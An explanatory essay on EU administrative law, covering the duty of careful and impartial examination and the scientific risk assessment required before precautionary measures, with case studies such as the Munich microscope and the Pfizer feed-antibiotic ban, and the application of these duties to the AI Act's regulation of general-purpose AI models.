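# The EU duty of careful and impartial examination and risk assessment before precautionary measures, and its application to general-purpose AI models

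## Who takes precautionary decisions in the EU, and who reviews them

European Union law allows the EU's institutions to restrict or ban a product before anyone has proved that it is dangerous. A precautionary measure is a protective measure that an authority takes while it is still scientifically uncertain whether a risk exists or how large it is. Well-known examples are bans on antibiotics in animal feed and on certain pesticides. The institution must first examine the case carefully and impartially, as the Court of Justice held in *Technische Universität München* (1991), and it must base the measure on a scientific risk assessment, as the Court of First Instance held in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002). The courts developed these requirements in cases about microscopes and feed additives. Since 2 August 2026, these requirements have also mattered to the companies that make the most capable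 AI models, because the European Commission can now order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### The institutions and the courts

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes legislation, enforces much of it, and adopts detailed measures, such as the approval of a pesticide, where legislation allows. The Council consists of ministers from the national governments and passes legislation, now mostly together with the European Parliament. It has sometimes decided on particular products too. In 1998, acting on a Commission proposal, it adopted a regulation banning four antibiotics from animal feed. Pfizer later challenged the regulation.

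For food and pesticides, a separate agency, the European Food Safety Authority, assesses the risk, and the Commission then decides how to respond. Leonelli (2021), in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, contrasts this arrangement with systems that leave both jobs to a technical agency. In the EU, the scientific assessors only inform the decision, while the political authorities, called risk managers in the literature, decide how much risk society should accept.

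Two courts review what the institutions do. The General Court hears most challenges first, including those that companies bring. It was called the Court of First Instance until the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, and older judgments use that name. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice only on a point of law, according to EUR-Lex's *General Court*. The General Court's assessment of the facts is therefore usually final, which is important in cases that depend on scientific evidence. A few disputes go straight to the Court of Justice, such as a Member State's challenge to a joint act of the Parliament and the Council, according to the European Parliament's *Competences of the Court of Justice of the European Union*.

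Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) governs direct challenges. In EUR-Lex's consolidated version (2012), it allows the courts to review any act of the Commission or the Council except recommendations and opinions, on four grounds: that the institution lacked the power to act, that it broke an essential procedural requirement, that it infringed the treaties or a rule of law relating to their application, or that it misused its powers. Challenges must be brought within two months, which leaves little time to commission an expert report.

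Member States and the main EU institutions can sue without showing any interest of their own. A company can challenge only an act addressed to it, an act of "direct and individual concern" to it, or a regulatory act that concerns it directly and needs no implementing measures. The second condition is hard to meet, though companies sometimes do. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *About the General Court*, the act must affect the company's legal situation because of characteristics that set it apart from everyone else. The case note *Precautionary principle* records that Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four antibiotics, and that Alpharma was the largest European supplier of another. Both asked the court to annul the 1998 regulation, and the court heard both cases even though the Council had addressed the regulation to neither company.

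If the challenge succeeds, the court declares the act void under Article 264 TFEU, and the act is treated as never having existed, though the court may preserve some of its effects. The court does not replace the act with its own decision. It leaves that to the institution, which may well reach the same result after a proper examination. For fines, however, the General Court can change the amount itself. Even the Commission's most prominent decisions on technology companies can be annulled. NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* (2026) reports that on 3 June 2026 the General Court annulled the designation of Meta's Marketplace under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition-oriented law on large digital companies, which it calls gatekeepers.

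An EU act can also be challenged indirectly, through a national court. If that court doubts whether the act is valid, it can refer the question to the EU courts under Article 267 TFEU, and a finding of invalidity has much the same practical effect as annulment. *Technische Universität München* began as a dispute between a university and a German customs office and reached the Court of Justice this way. In *TWD* (1994), however, the Court closed this route to anyone who could plainly have sued directly but let the two-month deadline pass.

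### Individual decisions and general measures

The rights a company has before an EU institution adopts an act depend on whom the act will bind. Under Article 288 TFEU, a regulation has "general application", while a decision that specifies its addressees binds only them. According to EUR-Lex's *Regulation*, a regulation applies to abstract categories of persons, not to identified ones. For example, a rule that no farmer may use a certain additive is a general measure, while an order to one manufacturer to recall one product is an individual decision.

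Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights (EUR-Lex, 2016 text) gives every person the right to be heard before an institution takes an "individual measure" that would affect them adversely. The Oxford legal scholar Paul Craig writes in his commentary on the provision, *Article 41*, that in practice this means notice of the case and an opportunity to respond. The institution can often limit the exchange to writing, and there is no general right to cross-examine. For general measures, the EU courts have consistently refused to recognise a right to be heard unless the treaty or specific legislation grants one.

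The leading authority for refusing a right to a hearing before legislation is *Atlanta* (1999), a case about the banana market. The importer had a good argument that a regulation should entitle a trader to a hearing just as a decision does, since a trader that loses its business hardly cares which of them caused the loss. The Court of Justice replied that the right applies to procedures concerning a particular person and does not extend to legislation that makes a choice of economic policy for traders generally.

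A later dispute over cigarette lighters tested whether the Commission must hear a company before adopting a general measure that affects it. In 2020 the Commission answered American steel and aluminium tariffs with extra duties on certain American products, including 20 per cent on a category of lighters in which the American firm Zippo was prominent. Zippo complained that it had not been heard first, and in 2023 the General Court agreed and annulled the duty on that category. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, whose role is to propose rulings to the Court of Justice, thought this clearly wrong. Her reasons, excerpted in FRA's *CJEU Case C‑811/23 P / Opinion* (2025), are partly practical, since almost every general measure harms somebody. In her view, an institution must consider the likely impact of its rules but not the particular circumstances of each person they affect. She added that a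 company may be individually concerned by a regulation, and so able to challenge it afterwards, without having had a right to a hearing beforehand.

Ćapeta still argued that, in a participatory democracy, affected companies must have some opportunity to express their concerns, and that an open call for information can provide it, as summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *2020 EU-US Tariff Dispute* (2025). The Commission had published such a call on its trade department's website, and Zippo had not answered. On 29 January 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had not breached Zippo's right to be heard, as Del Vecchio (2026) reported in *Zippo's right to a hearing wasn't breached, top EU court rules*. The Court set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back, according to MLex's *US lighter tariff dispute with EU referred back to lower court*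 (2026).

A regulation can contain what is really an individual decision about a named person, so an act's label does not settle whether it is a general measure. General measures are still subject to other procedural duties. Article 296 TFEU requires a statement of reasons for all legal acts, and the explanation must be full enough for those affected to challenge the act and for a court to review it. Craig also cites *Pfizer* as an example of the courts applying the duty of careful examination outside its original fields. The company had no right to a hearing before the Council adopted the feed regulation, but it could insist that the Council examine the evidence properly.

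### Discretion and manifest error

An institution has discretion when the law leaves it a choice among several acceptable answers. For example, the law gives no single correct answer to how much antibiotic resistance a society should tolerate in exchange for cheaper meat, and a judge is no better placed than a minister to choose one. So when an institution has wide discretion, the court checks, among other things, whether the institution made a manifest error of assessment, meaning an error plain enough for a court to annul the decision despite that discretion. The court does not ask whether it would have made the same decision.

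Suppose five competent studies of a feed additive reach different conclusions. If an institution gives more weight to the three that raise concerns, a court will normally accept that choice as long as the institution can explain it. But the institution makes a manifest error if it blames the additive for an effect that the researchers found in a different chemical. Most litigation falls between these two examples.

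Leonelli traces this discretion to the precautionary principle itself. Political authorities have the last word because science alone cannot settle whether an uncertain risk is worth running. That judgment also involves public opinion, the distribution of harms and benefits, and the level of protection the EU has chosen. On this view, the principle also limits the discretion it creates. Leonelli criticises the courts for discussing the breadth of the discretion more than its purpose, which makes it hard to win a case against a measure for protecting too little.

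### The precautionary principle in the treaties and legislation

Article 191(2) TFEU provides that EU environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle" but does not define the principle. Article 191(3) requires the EU to take account of available scientific and technical data, and of the potential benefits and costs of acting or not acting.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the fullest official account of the principle. It is guidance and does not change the treaty or legislation. The Commission wrote it partly because the Council had asked for clear guidelines in 1999, and partly to keep governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. The Commission took the principle to cover human, animal and plant health as well as the environment.

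The Commission divided the handling of risk into assessment, management and communication. In risk assessment, scientists identify a hazard, work out who is exposed to it and characterise the resulting risk. In risk management, the authority decides what level of risk is acceptable and which measure to take. The Commission called deciding what risk is acceptable "an eminently political responsibility". It placed the precautionary principle in risk management, and warned against confusing it with the caution that scientists build into their own estimates, for example by adding a safety margin.

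According to the Commission, an authority may invoke the precautionary principle once it has identified potentially dangerous effects and a scientific evaluation has left the risk too uncertain to determine. The evaluation should be as complete as possible but need not be wholly quantitative. The Commission drew on world trade law, which allows provisional health measures when evidence is insufficient. It read that law as accepting a less objective appraisal of the risk than usual while still requiring some evaluation. A provisional measure lasts as long as the science remains incomplete and the risk too high, and the authority must review it as new data come in.

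Even then, the authority may decide to do nothing, fund research or issue a recommendation. If it does intervene, it must first examine the costs and benefits, including non-economic ones. The measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory and consistent with measures the authority has taken in similar cases. A total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but in other cases it is excessive. The European Parliament's research service found that most experts agreed that the principle does not in itself require a ban or a reversal of the burden of proof, but that experts were divided over how to determine when precaution is warranted (EPRS, 2015).

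The Commission's position on the burden of proof depended on the kind of product. Companies that need authorisation before selling a product, such as a medicine or pesticide, must do the scientific work to show that it is safe. For other products, users or public authorities may have to show the danger. The Commission accepted that a particular precautionary measure can shift that burden to the producer, but it declined to make this a general rule.

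Two years later, the EU defined the precautionary principle in law, but only for food. Article 7 of the General Food Law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), applies when an assessment of the available information identifies a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. The authority may then take provisional measures until further information allows a more comprehensive risk assessment. The measures must be proportionate and must not restrict trade more than the chosen level of protection requires.

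Leonelli prefers the Commission's wording because it covers more kinds of uncertainty. Scientists may not know whether a substance can cause harm, they may know that it can but lack data on people's actual exposure to it, or they may have two credible models that give different results. The food definition is easiest to apply to the first situation, whereas the Communication's reference to evidence that is "insufficient, inconclusive, or uncertain" covers all three.

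### The AI Act and the AI Office

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it regulates particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the prohibited practices and gives examples of high-risk uses, such as exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into many different products. The most capable of them may present what the Act calls systemic risk, a risk specific to such models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 52 of the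 Act, as it stood in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 52*), the Commission may designate a model as presenting systemic risk, which places extra duties on its provider.

The AI Office carries out most of the work on general-purpose AI models. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Its formal decisions are therefore Commission decisions, which a company can challenge under Article 263 TFEU. The general principles of EU administrative law apply to the Office for the same reason, and would apply even if it were independent because, as Craig notes, they bind all EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. A company has a right to be heard before the Commission designates its model, because designation is an individual measure. The Charter gives no such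 right before the Commission amends the criteria for designation, which is a general measure.

How far the precautionary principle itself extends to AI is less clear. Harm to health falls within the scope the Commission set out in 2000. Harm to fundamental rights or to "society as a whole" does not obviously do so, and neither Article 191 nor the General Food Law supports including it. The Act requires no authorisation before a company releases a general-purpose model, so under the Commission's scheme the authority will often have to show that the model is dangerous. The Act makes an exception for models that meet its test of high-impact capabilities, where the provider has to argue that no systemic risk exists.

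The duty of careful examination raises no such doubt about its scope, because it applies whatever the subject. But the duty does not specify how much evidence an authority needs before it acts against a danger it cannot yet prove, and neither does the treaty or the Communication.

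## The duty to examine a case carefully and impartially

The standard wording of the duty of careful examination comes from a customs dispute. In the Court of Justice's *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), a German university and a customs office disagreed about whether an electron microscope could be imported into the European Community, the EU's predecessor, without import duty. Safety was not at issue, but the Commission had to settle a technical question on which it had no information of its own, so it relied on outside experts, as it often does when it regulates risk.

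### The Munich microscope

Between June 1979 and March 1981 the Technical University of Munich imported a scanning electron microscope, the JSM-35 C, from a manufacturer in Tokyo. Its chemistry, biology and geology departments wanted the instrument to research subjects ranging from minerals to plastics and food. A Community regulation exempted scientific instruments for non-commercial use from import duty unless a manufacturer in the Community made an instrument of "equivalent scientific value".

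The customs office initially admitted the microscope duty-free, but in 1982 it demanded DM 31,110 in duty and DM 3,746 in import turnover tax. When the university objected, the office asked the Commission to intervene. In July 1983 the Commission decided that the PSEM 500 X, a Philips instrument made in the Netherlands, was equivalent to the university's microscope. The university went to court, and the case reached the Bundesfinanzhof, Germany's federal tax court.

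The Court of Justice had been willing to strike down such decisions only for a manifest error or a misuse of power, because the questions were technical. Germany's Bundesfinanzhof doubted that this was enough. It thought the Commission's fact-finding should be subject to review even though the comparison was technical.

The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needs discretion when a procedure involves complex technical evaluations, and it did not compare the microscopes itself. But it held that discretion makes procedural guarantees even more important, and it named three. The institution must "examine carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the individual case", the person concerned must be able to make their views known, and the decision must contain adequate reasons. Only then can a court verify that the facts and legal conditions on which the discretion depends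 were present. Even a judge who cannot tell whether two microscopes are equivalent can check who compared them, what information they had and how they explained the result.

The Commission had breached the duty of careful examination by relying on an expert group without evidence that its members had the necessary knowledge. It admitted that it had always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information about the instruments. The Court held that the group could therefore do its job only if its members knew the fields in which the university would use the microscope, or took advice from people who did. Neither the minutes of the group's meeting nor the court hearing showed that the members had such knowledge of chemistry, biology or "geographical sciences" (the term in the English text). The Court did not need to find the experts incompetent, since the lack of evidence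 of their competence was enough. An institution that depends on advisers would therefore be wise to keep a record of their qualifications.

The Commission's procedural regulation also did not let the university, as importer, explain its position to the expert group, comment on the group's information or respond to its recommendation. The Court held that the comparison had to start from the intended use, and the university knew best what its research required of a microscope. It was therefore entitled to put its case during the Commission's procedure and, where necessary, to comment on the documents, even though the regulation did not provide for this.

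The Commission had copied the wording of its reasons from a decision it adopted in December 1981. It did not give a sufficient scientific explanation of why the Philips instrument was equivalent, so the university could not tell whether the Commission had made a mistake.

The Court treated these as three separate breaches and declared the decision invalid, more than ten years after the university had imported the microscope. It did not decide whether the Philips instrument was equivalent.

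The judgment's requirement of certainty should not apply to precautionary measures. The Court said that the authorities could refuse the exemption only if their investigation had established "for certain" that an equivalent instrument existed. It derived this requirement from the customs legislation, which aimed to let scientific materials in as freely as possible. The general duty of careful examination does not require certainty, and an authority that had to be certain could never take a precautionary measure.

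### What the duty requires

Before an EU institution makes a decision, it must gather the factual and legal information it needs to exercise its discretion, and it must examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially. *Between Discretion and Proportionality* (Hofmann, 2020) calls this an "information-based" principle and traces it to *Netherlands v High Authority*, a 1955 judgment on maximum steel prices. In that case, the Court examined whether the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had carried out the studies and consultations that the treaty required, and then whether the findings supported the decision. An institution can therefore breach the duty by collecting too little information, or by collecting enough and ignoring it.

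*Inquisitorial Procedures and General Principles of Law* (Hofmann, 2013) explains that the duty applies from when an institution decides whether to follow up a complaint until it adopts its final decision. The duty can also require an institution to examine a measure's side effects. For example, when the Council reformed its support for cotton growers, a proper study of the reform had to consider the effects on the ginning mills near the Spanish cotton fields.

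An institution's duty to investigate has limits. In *Sytraval*, a dispute over government subsidies, a competitor had complained to the Commission. The Court of First Instance held that the Commission must automatically examine any objection the competitor would certainly have raised had it known all the facts. The Court of Justice rejected this on appeal, accepting only that a diligent examination may sometimes require the Commission to look into matters the complainant has not expressly raised. Some legislation also allows an institution to decide on the facts available when a company withholds information. Hofmann regards such rules as exceptions to the duty that must be read narrowly.

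### How the duty differs from its neighbours

Suppose the Commission bans a wood preservative after reading only a newspaper article, and later studies prove the preservative causes cancer. The ban was correct, but the Commission breached the duty of careful examination, and a court could annul the ban for that reason alone. If the Commission had read every study and consulted good toxicologists, it would have met the duty even if later research proved the ban mistaken. The manufacturer would then need another ground for annulment, such as a manifest error of assessment.

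In practice, care and the merits are harder to separate than this. Hofmann points out that review of the duty looks procedural but essentially concerns questions directly related to the substance of the decision, and that it can become very strict. A court that asks whether the findings support the decision, as in the steel case, is close to asking whether the decision was reasonable.

Careful examination and absence of bias are separate requirements. A manufacturer could object to an official who owns shares in a rival handling its case, even if that official studied the preservative thoroughly. In the Munich case, the Commission lost although nobody accused it or its experts of favouring Philips. The word "impartially" in the duty also covers more than conflicts of interest. An official with nothing to gain who collects only the studies that show harm has not examined the case impartially.

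Holding a hearing does not fulfil the duty of careful examination, because an institution can hear a manufacturer and still fail to examine its test data. Where the law gives a right to a hearing, the institution must hold one even if its examination is thorough. The two requirements often overlap, since the person affected may have information that the institution lacks, as the university did. Hofmann describes how the Court linked them by requiring institutions to hear the parties and reflect their points in decisions.

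Courts usually look for evidence of care in the statement of reasons, but giving reasons is a separate requirement. If the Commission investigates the preservative for two years and then publishes a one-sentence ban, its reasons are inadequate even if its examination was excellent. It can also publish forty persuasive pages that rely on a figure nobody checked, in which case it has given reasons but has not examined the case carefully. The institution does not have to answer every argument in its reasons. According to Hofmann, it may concentrate on the decisive facts and legal considerations.

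### Paintbrushes and the limits of compensation

A month before the Munich judgment, five of the same judges decided *Detlef Nölle, trading as "Eugen Nölle" v Hauptzollamt Bremen-Freihafen* (1991), a Court of Justice case about Chinese paintbrushes. The Council had imposed a 69 per cent anti-dumping duty, a charge on goods that exporters sell below their normal value. Because China had no market economy, the institutions did not trust its prices and calculated the normal value from prices in Sri Lanka. Nölle, a German importer, argued that Sri Lanka was a poor comparison and suggested Taiwan.

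Nölle's evidence was good. Sri Lanka made about 750,000 brushes a year, or 1.25 per cent of the 60 million that China exported to the Community. The institutions normally treated 5 per cent as the minimum for a representative market. Sri Lankan prices were also higher than those of two representative producers in the Community, which raised doubts about whether competition set them. The Commission had reported that the two main Taiwanese producers refused to cooperate, but the wording of its letter to them and the extremely short deadline had made cooperation practically impossible.

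The Court of Justice declared the anti-dumping regulation invalid. It held that the institutions did not have to consider every country a party proposed, but that they should have examined Taiwan in greater depth once they had reason to doubt the choice of Sri Lanka. On this reasoning, the duty requires a serious inquiry into a specific and well-supported doubt, but perhaps not into a bare suggestion. Strictly speaking, however, the Court based its ruling on the anti-dumping legislation, which required the institutions to determine the normal value "in an appropriate and not unreasonable manner".

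Nölle then sued for compensation, mainly for legal costs and the interest on money it had borrowed to pay the duties. In the Court of First Instance's *Detlef Nölle v Council of the European Union and Commission* (1995), the institutions argued that they had never owed Nölle a duty of care. The Council said that principles of proper administration protected the general interest. The Commission said it alone decided how to run the investigation.

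The Court of First Instance disagreed. It reinterpreted the 1991 ruling as a finding that the institutions had breached the principle of care, and called that principle "a rule protecting individuals". An independent importer had no right to a fair hearing, because the investigation targeted foreign producers and exporters. But if the importer had taken part as an interested party and raised real doubts, the Commission had to consider the importer's arguments seriously.

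Nölle received no compensation for the losses that the regulation had caused, even though it had been struck down for carelessness. The institutions had to pay only for a "sufficiently serious" breach, meaning that they had manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of their powers. The Commission had made some effort to investigate Taiwan, though an inadequate one. The court added that a better investigation might still have led to the choice of Sri Lanka.

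### The Charter and the Ombudsman

Article 41(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person the right to have their affairs handled "impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time". It does not mention careful examination by name, but the courts have read that duty into it. Hofmann quotes the General Court's 2014 judgment in *Intel*, a competition case, which held that the principle of sound administration in Article 41 entails the duty to examine a case carefully and impartially. National authorities must also observe the duty when they act within the scope of EU law.

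The EU courts initially disagreed on this point. In *max.mobil* (2002), the Court of First Instance linked the careful treatment of a telecoms company's complaint to a general right to sound administration. The Court of Justice overturned that assessment three years later. According to Hofmann, it preferred to base the duty on the Commission's particular obligations in competition complaints, though it did not dispute the link with good administration. The duty has since become so common in the case law that some commentators consider "good administration" almost synonymous with it. Hofmann thinks they exaggerate, since good administration includes other principles, including the rights listed in Article 41(2). An analysis for the European Parliament likewise proposed a separate recital on the duty of care for a draft regulation on administrative procedure.

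*Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 4 April 2017* (2017), usually called *Ombudsman v Staelen*, is the Court of Justice's fullest account of the consequences of carelessness. Claire Staelen had passed a recruitment competition for EU officials, and the European Parliament had put her on a list of suitable candidates. She complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the Parliament had mismanaged the list. The Ombudsman conducted two inquiries and cleared the Parliament both times.

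The Ombudsman's inquiries were poor. It wrote that an inspection had confirmed a statement in the Parliament's written opinion, but the opinion contained no such statement. It also accepted the Parliament's claim that the other successful candidates had all found posts within two years. That claim turned out to be wrong, and the Ombudsman had not asked for the recruitment dates, although it had the power to demand proof.

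The General Court awarded Staelen €7,000 and held that any breach of the duty by the Ombudsman was serious enough for compensation. On appeal, the Court of Justice ruled that this holding was an error of law. The duty is inherent in the principle of sound administration and applies generally to the EU administration's dealings with the public. However, an institution with discretion must pay compensation only if it has gravely and manifestly disregarded the limits of that discretion. A court should consider, among other things, how obvious the lack of care was, whether it was excusable, and whether the resulting conclusions were unreasonable.

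The Court then applied this stricter test itself, found the Ombudsman's errors inexcusable and awarded the same €7,000. It judged the misdescription of the opinion most severely, because an institution has little or no discretion in describing a document's contents. It found that two late replies to Staelen's letters did not justify compensation. The judgment makes it risky for a regulator to accept an interested party's explanation on a central point without trying to verify it.

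### An individual right, an objective standard or a tool of review

Scholars describe the duty in three ways, and the description chosen affects who can rely on the duty and what they can obtain. Nehl (1999) discussed the principle of care alongside the right to be heard and access to information in *Principles of administrative procedure in EC Law*, as part of an emerging body of "process rights" and procedural standards. If the duty is an individual right, the person affected can claim compensation for a breach, and the institution cannot reply that it owed care only to the general public.

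*Nölle* and *Staelen* support this view. Hofmann says that the Court of Justice explicitly found in *Staelen* that the duty is a right intended to protect individuals, but the sentence he quotes describes the duty only as inherent in sound administration. The award of compensation is better evidence, because the Court could not have ordered it unless the Ombudsman had broken a rule that protects individuals.

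But an individual right does not explain all of the case law. The claimant in the 1955 steel case was a government, and the measure was general. According to Hofmann, when the Court of Justice reviewed legislation in later cases, including *Vodafone* (2010), it looked to the Commission's impact assessments for proof of care. Such cases are easier to explain if the duty is an objective standard that every lawful measure must meet, whoever challenges it. The Munich judgment can be read either way. The Court of Justice introduced all the guarantees as "rights", but then described being heard and receiving reasons as rights of the person concerned, and careful examination as a duty of the institution.

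Hofmann accepts both descriptions but focuses on how judges use the duty. In his account, it helps them decide how closely to review a decision, so that they can respect an institution's discretion without leaving it unchecked. This fits the Munich judgment, where the Court justified the guarantees by its own need to verify the facts. His account also explains why the guarantees matter more as discretion grows. The danger is that judges may make the decision themselves while saying they are checking procedure.

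The legal scholar Mendes (2016), in *Discretion, Care and Public Interests in the EU Administration*, has nearly the opposite worry. She agrees that the courts have used careful examination to review discretion closely, but argues that they have reviewed only technical accuracy and not how institutions weigh public interests. She doubts that the two can be separated. For example, the EU's securities regulator may restrict short selling, a way of profiting from falling prices, if national authorities have not adequately addressed a threat to the markets. To judge what is adequate, the regulator must both apply financial expertise and weigh competing interests.

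On this argument, an institution could assemble a faultless technical file and never have to account for the interests that the legislation requires it to pursue. Mendes contrasts the courts with the European Ombudsman, who has judged an institution's choices against the legislation that defines its task. The usual defence of the courts is the separation of powers, and she accepts that judges should not obstruct choices that respect the law. Her objection still has force for precautionary measures. A company can use the duty of careful examination to challenge how an institution handled the evidence, but the duty is much less useful for challenging the level of risk that the institution chose.

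## How much evidence of risk a precautionary measure needs

Pfizer and Alpharma lost their cases even though everyone in court agreed that nobody had proved their antibiotics dangerous. The judges asked whether the Council had enough evidence to conclude that a risk existed, and whether it had assessed that evidence properly. The Court of First Instance set out this test in paragraphs 139 to 163 of *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002) and, almost word for word, in paragraphs 152 to 176 of *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided on the same day.

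### The ban on four feed antibiotics

Community legislation of 1970 allowed farmers to add small doses of certain antibiotics to the feed of poultry, pigs and calves. The animals grew faster and needed less food to reach slaughter weight. But bacteria exposed to an antibiotic can become resistant to it, and sometimes to related ones (cross-resistance). By the late 1990s many scientists suspected that resistance was passing from farm animals to people, though they broadly agreed that the main cause of resistance in humans was the overuse of antibiotics in human medicine.

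On 17 December 1998 the Council adopted Regulation 2821/98, which withdrew the authorisation of four of these growth promoters: virginiamycin, bacitracin zinc, tylosin phosphate and spiramycin. The four made up 15 per cent of veterinary antibiotic sales in the EU, according to The Irish Times' *EU bans four antibiotic products in animal feed*.

A growth promoter could endanger people only if resistance developed in the animals, reached humans, and made a drug that doctors used against dangerous infections less effective. Resistant bacteria could reach people on badly handled meat, in polluted water or through contact with dung. They could then settle in the human gut and cause infections themselves, or pass their resistance genes to other bacteria that cause disease.

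Farmers had used virginiamycin for more than thirty years, but doctors did not prescribe it. The worry was that bacteria resistant to it would also resist two related drugs, pristinamycin and Synercid. French doctors had long prescribed pristinamycin. Synercid was new and not yet authorised in the Community. Hospitals were seeing more bacteria that resisted vancomycin, the main treatment for certain dangerous infections, and Synercid might become the last drug that worked against them. Bacitracin zinc, by contrast, was already in about 100 authorised human medicines, mostly for infections of the skin, eyes, mouth and similar areas. Chia and colleagues had suggested in 1995 that it might also help against vancomycin-resistant bacteria.

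Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998, after its state veterinary laboratory reported that the same resistance gene, satA, occurred in bacteria from farm animals and in bacteria that had infected hospital patients in France. The laboratory conceded there was no serious threat to public health yet, because Danish doctors did not use this family of antibiotics. Sweden wanted the Community to withdraw all eight antibiotics then authorised as growth promoters, and its terms of accession required a decision by the end of 1998. The Commission sent its proposal to the Council on 11 December, and the Council adopted it six days later.

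The Council banned the four antibiotics that doctors also used or that could cause cross-resistance to drugs doctors used, and left the others on the market. It called the ban an interim measure, and the regulation required the Commission to re-examine it before the end of 2000 in light of new research.

Pfizer and Alpharma asked for the ban to be suspended while their cases were pending. The President of the Court of First Instance refused on 30 June 1999, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health (*Press Release No 48/99*, 1999). The court heard the parties in July 2001 and dismissed both actions on 11 September 2002.

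### Between proof and conjecture

The Court of First Instance held that the institutions may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, and before anyone has suffered harm. The Council therefore did not have to prove that the antibiotics were harmful.

An institution may not act on a hypothetical risk, meaning one that rests on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". It does not need proof of the risk, but the risk must appear, in the court's words, "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time". The court did not specify a percentage or minimum number of studies for meeting this standard.

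A court judges the measure on the facts the institution had, or should have had, when it acted. Later research clearing a product therefore does not make the original ban unlawful, but the institution must take that research into account when it reviews the measure. In 2001 the Commission's Scientific Steering Committee noted that nobody had thoroughly evaluated the risks of bacitracin zinc before it was banned. Alpharma relied on this, but the court replied that the institutions could act without a full assessment if the data for one did not exist.

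Pfizer accused the institutions of demanding zero risk. No company can prove that a drug or chemical carries no risk now or in the future, and Pfizer argued that demanding such proof would soon paralyse innovation. The Court of First Instance agreed that zero risk is not a lawful standard, and even the Council accepted this. The treaty required a high level of health protection, but not necessarily the highest technically possible.

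The court also distinguished a hazard from a risk. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, while the size of a risk depends on how probable and how serious the harm is. Resistant bacteria in a chicken, for example, are a hazard, and the risk they pose to a hospital patient depends on how often they survive slaughter, washing and cooking, whether they or their genes then establish themselves in people, and what happens if the patient's drug fails.

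The parties also disagreed about who had to prove what. Pfizer said that the authorities must show that harm was probable, and that people should accept very small risks in exchange for a product's benefits. The Council said that a company must always be able to show that its product still meets the conditions for authorisation. The Court of First Instance adopted neither position. At paragraphs 164 and 165 of *Pfizer*, which have no counterpart in *Alpharma*, it held that the institutions had to show that their scientific risk assessment was as thorough as the circumstances allowed, and that it gave them enough information to conclude, on an objective scientific basis, that a risk existed. The authority therefore bears the burden of proof, but it must prove the quality of its assessment rather than the harm itself.

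### Scientific assessment and political choice

Whether the evidence justifies a measure also depends on how much risk the institution is willing to accept. The court kept the Commission's division between the scientists' assessment and the political choice of an acceptable level of risk. It included both in "risk assessment", but insisted that they not be confused. Political authorities set the acceptable level by deciding how probable and how serious a harm must be before society should no longer have to accept it.

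The EU institutions may consider how severe and widespread the harm would be, whether it would be lasting or reversible, and whether it might appear only years later. They may also consider how concrete the risk looks given present knowledge. They have broad discretion here.

The scientific stage has stricter requirements. The institution must assign it to experts whose advice meets the standards of excellence, independence and transparency, and must use the best available data and the latest international research. In *Alpharma*, the Council argued that a committee of national representatives had already examined the science. The Court of First Instance held that the committee's examination was not scientific advice, because the committee was a political body and the published reports of its meetings contained no structured scientific analysis.

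A full assessment may take years, and sometimes the necessary data do not exist. The institution must then choose between waiting for more research and acting on the evidence it has. It may act at very short notice if the measure appears essential given the level of risk it has decided to accept, but the assessment must still be as thorough as the circumstances permit. The court gave the example of mad cow disease. On 20 March 1996, British government advisers issued a statement on a likely link between the cattle disease and a fatal human one. The Commission had no obligation to consult its own scientific committee before banning exports of British beef, but it did so, and the committee made recommendations on 22 and 24 March.

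The Court of First Instance based the requirement of thoroughness on the duty of careful examination (*Alpharma*, paragraphs 181 to 183; *Pfizer*, paragraphs 170 to 172). An institution taking precautionary measures can seriously harm a company's legal position on the basis of incomplete knowledge, so the court considered the guarantees in the Munich microscope judgment even more important here. It concluded that a thorough scientific risk assessment, based on excellent, transparent and independent advice, is "an important procedural guarantee" against arbitrary measures. A company can therefore win by showing that the assessment was inadequate, without showing that its product is safe.

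### The same evidence under two levels of acceptable risk

In a hypothetical case, laboratory experiments show that a feed additive makes animal bacteria resistant to antibiotics and that the resistance genes can move to human bacteria, but nobody knows whether this happens often enough on farms to matter. Scientists estimate a 5 to 20 per cent chance that the additive will eventually cause about 40 deaths a year. Otherwise, they expect it to cause none.

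Suppose one legislature has decided not to accept more than a 1 per cent chance of harm on this scale. Even the lowest estimate is above its limit, so it may ban the additive. A second legislature attaches more importance to cheap meat and accepts a chance of up to 25 per cent. Even the highest estimate is below that limit, so by its own standard it has no reason to act. Both have read the evidence correctly. (In the EU, someone might challenge the second limit as incompatible with a high level of health protection, but that would be an objection to the policy and not to the science.)

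A limit of 10 per cent would be harder to apply, because it falls within the range of estimates. The legislature could act on the higher estimates or wait for better data, and the court's test appears to allow either. If withdrawing the additive would end the problem within months, the legislature might reasonably tolerate a higher probability of harm in the meantime. But if the scientists had no experiments and could say only that they could not rule out harm, the risk would be hypothetical, and even the first legislature could not act on it. That legislature also could not set its limit at zero, because no additive could meet that limit.

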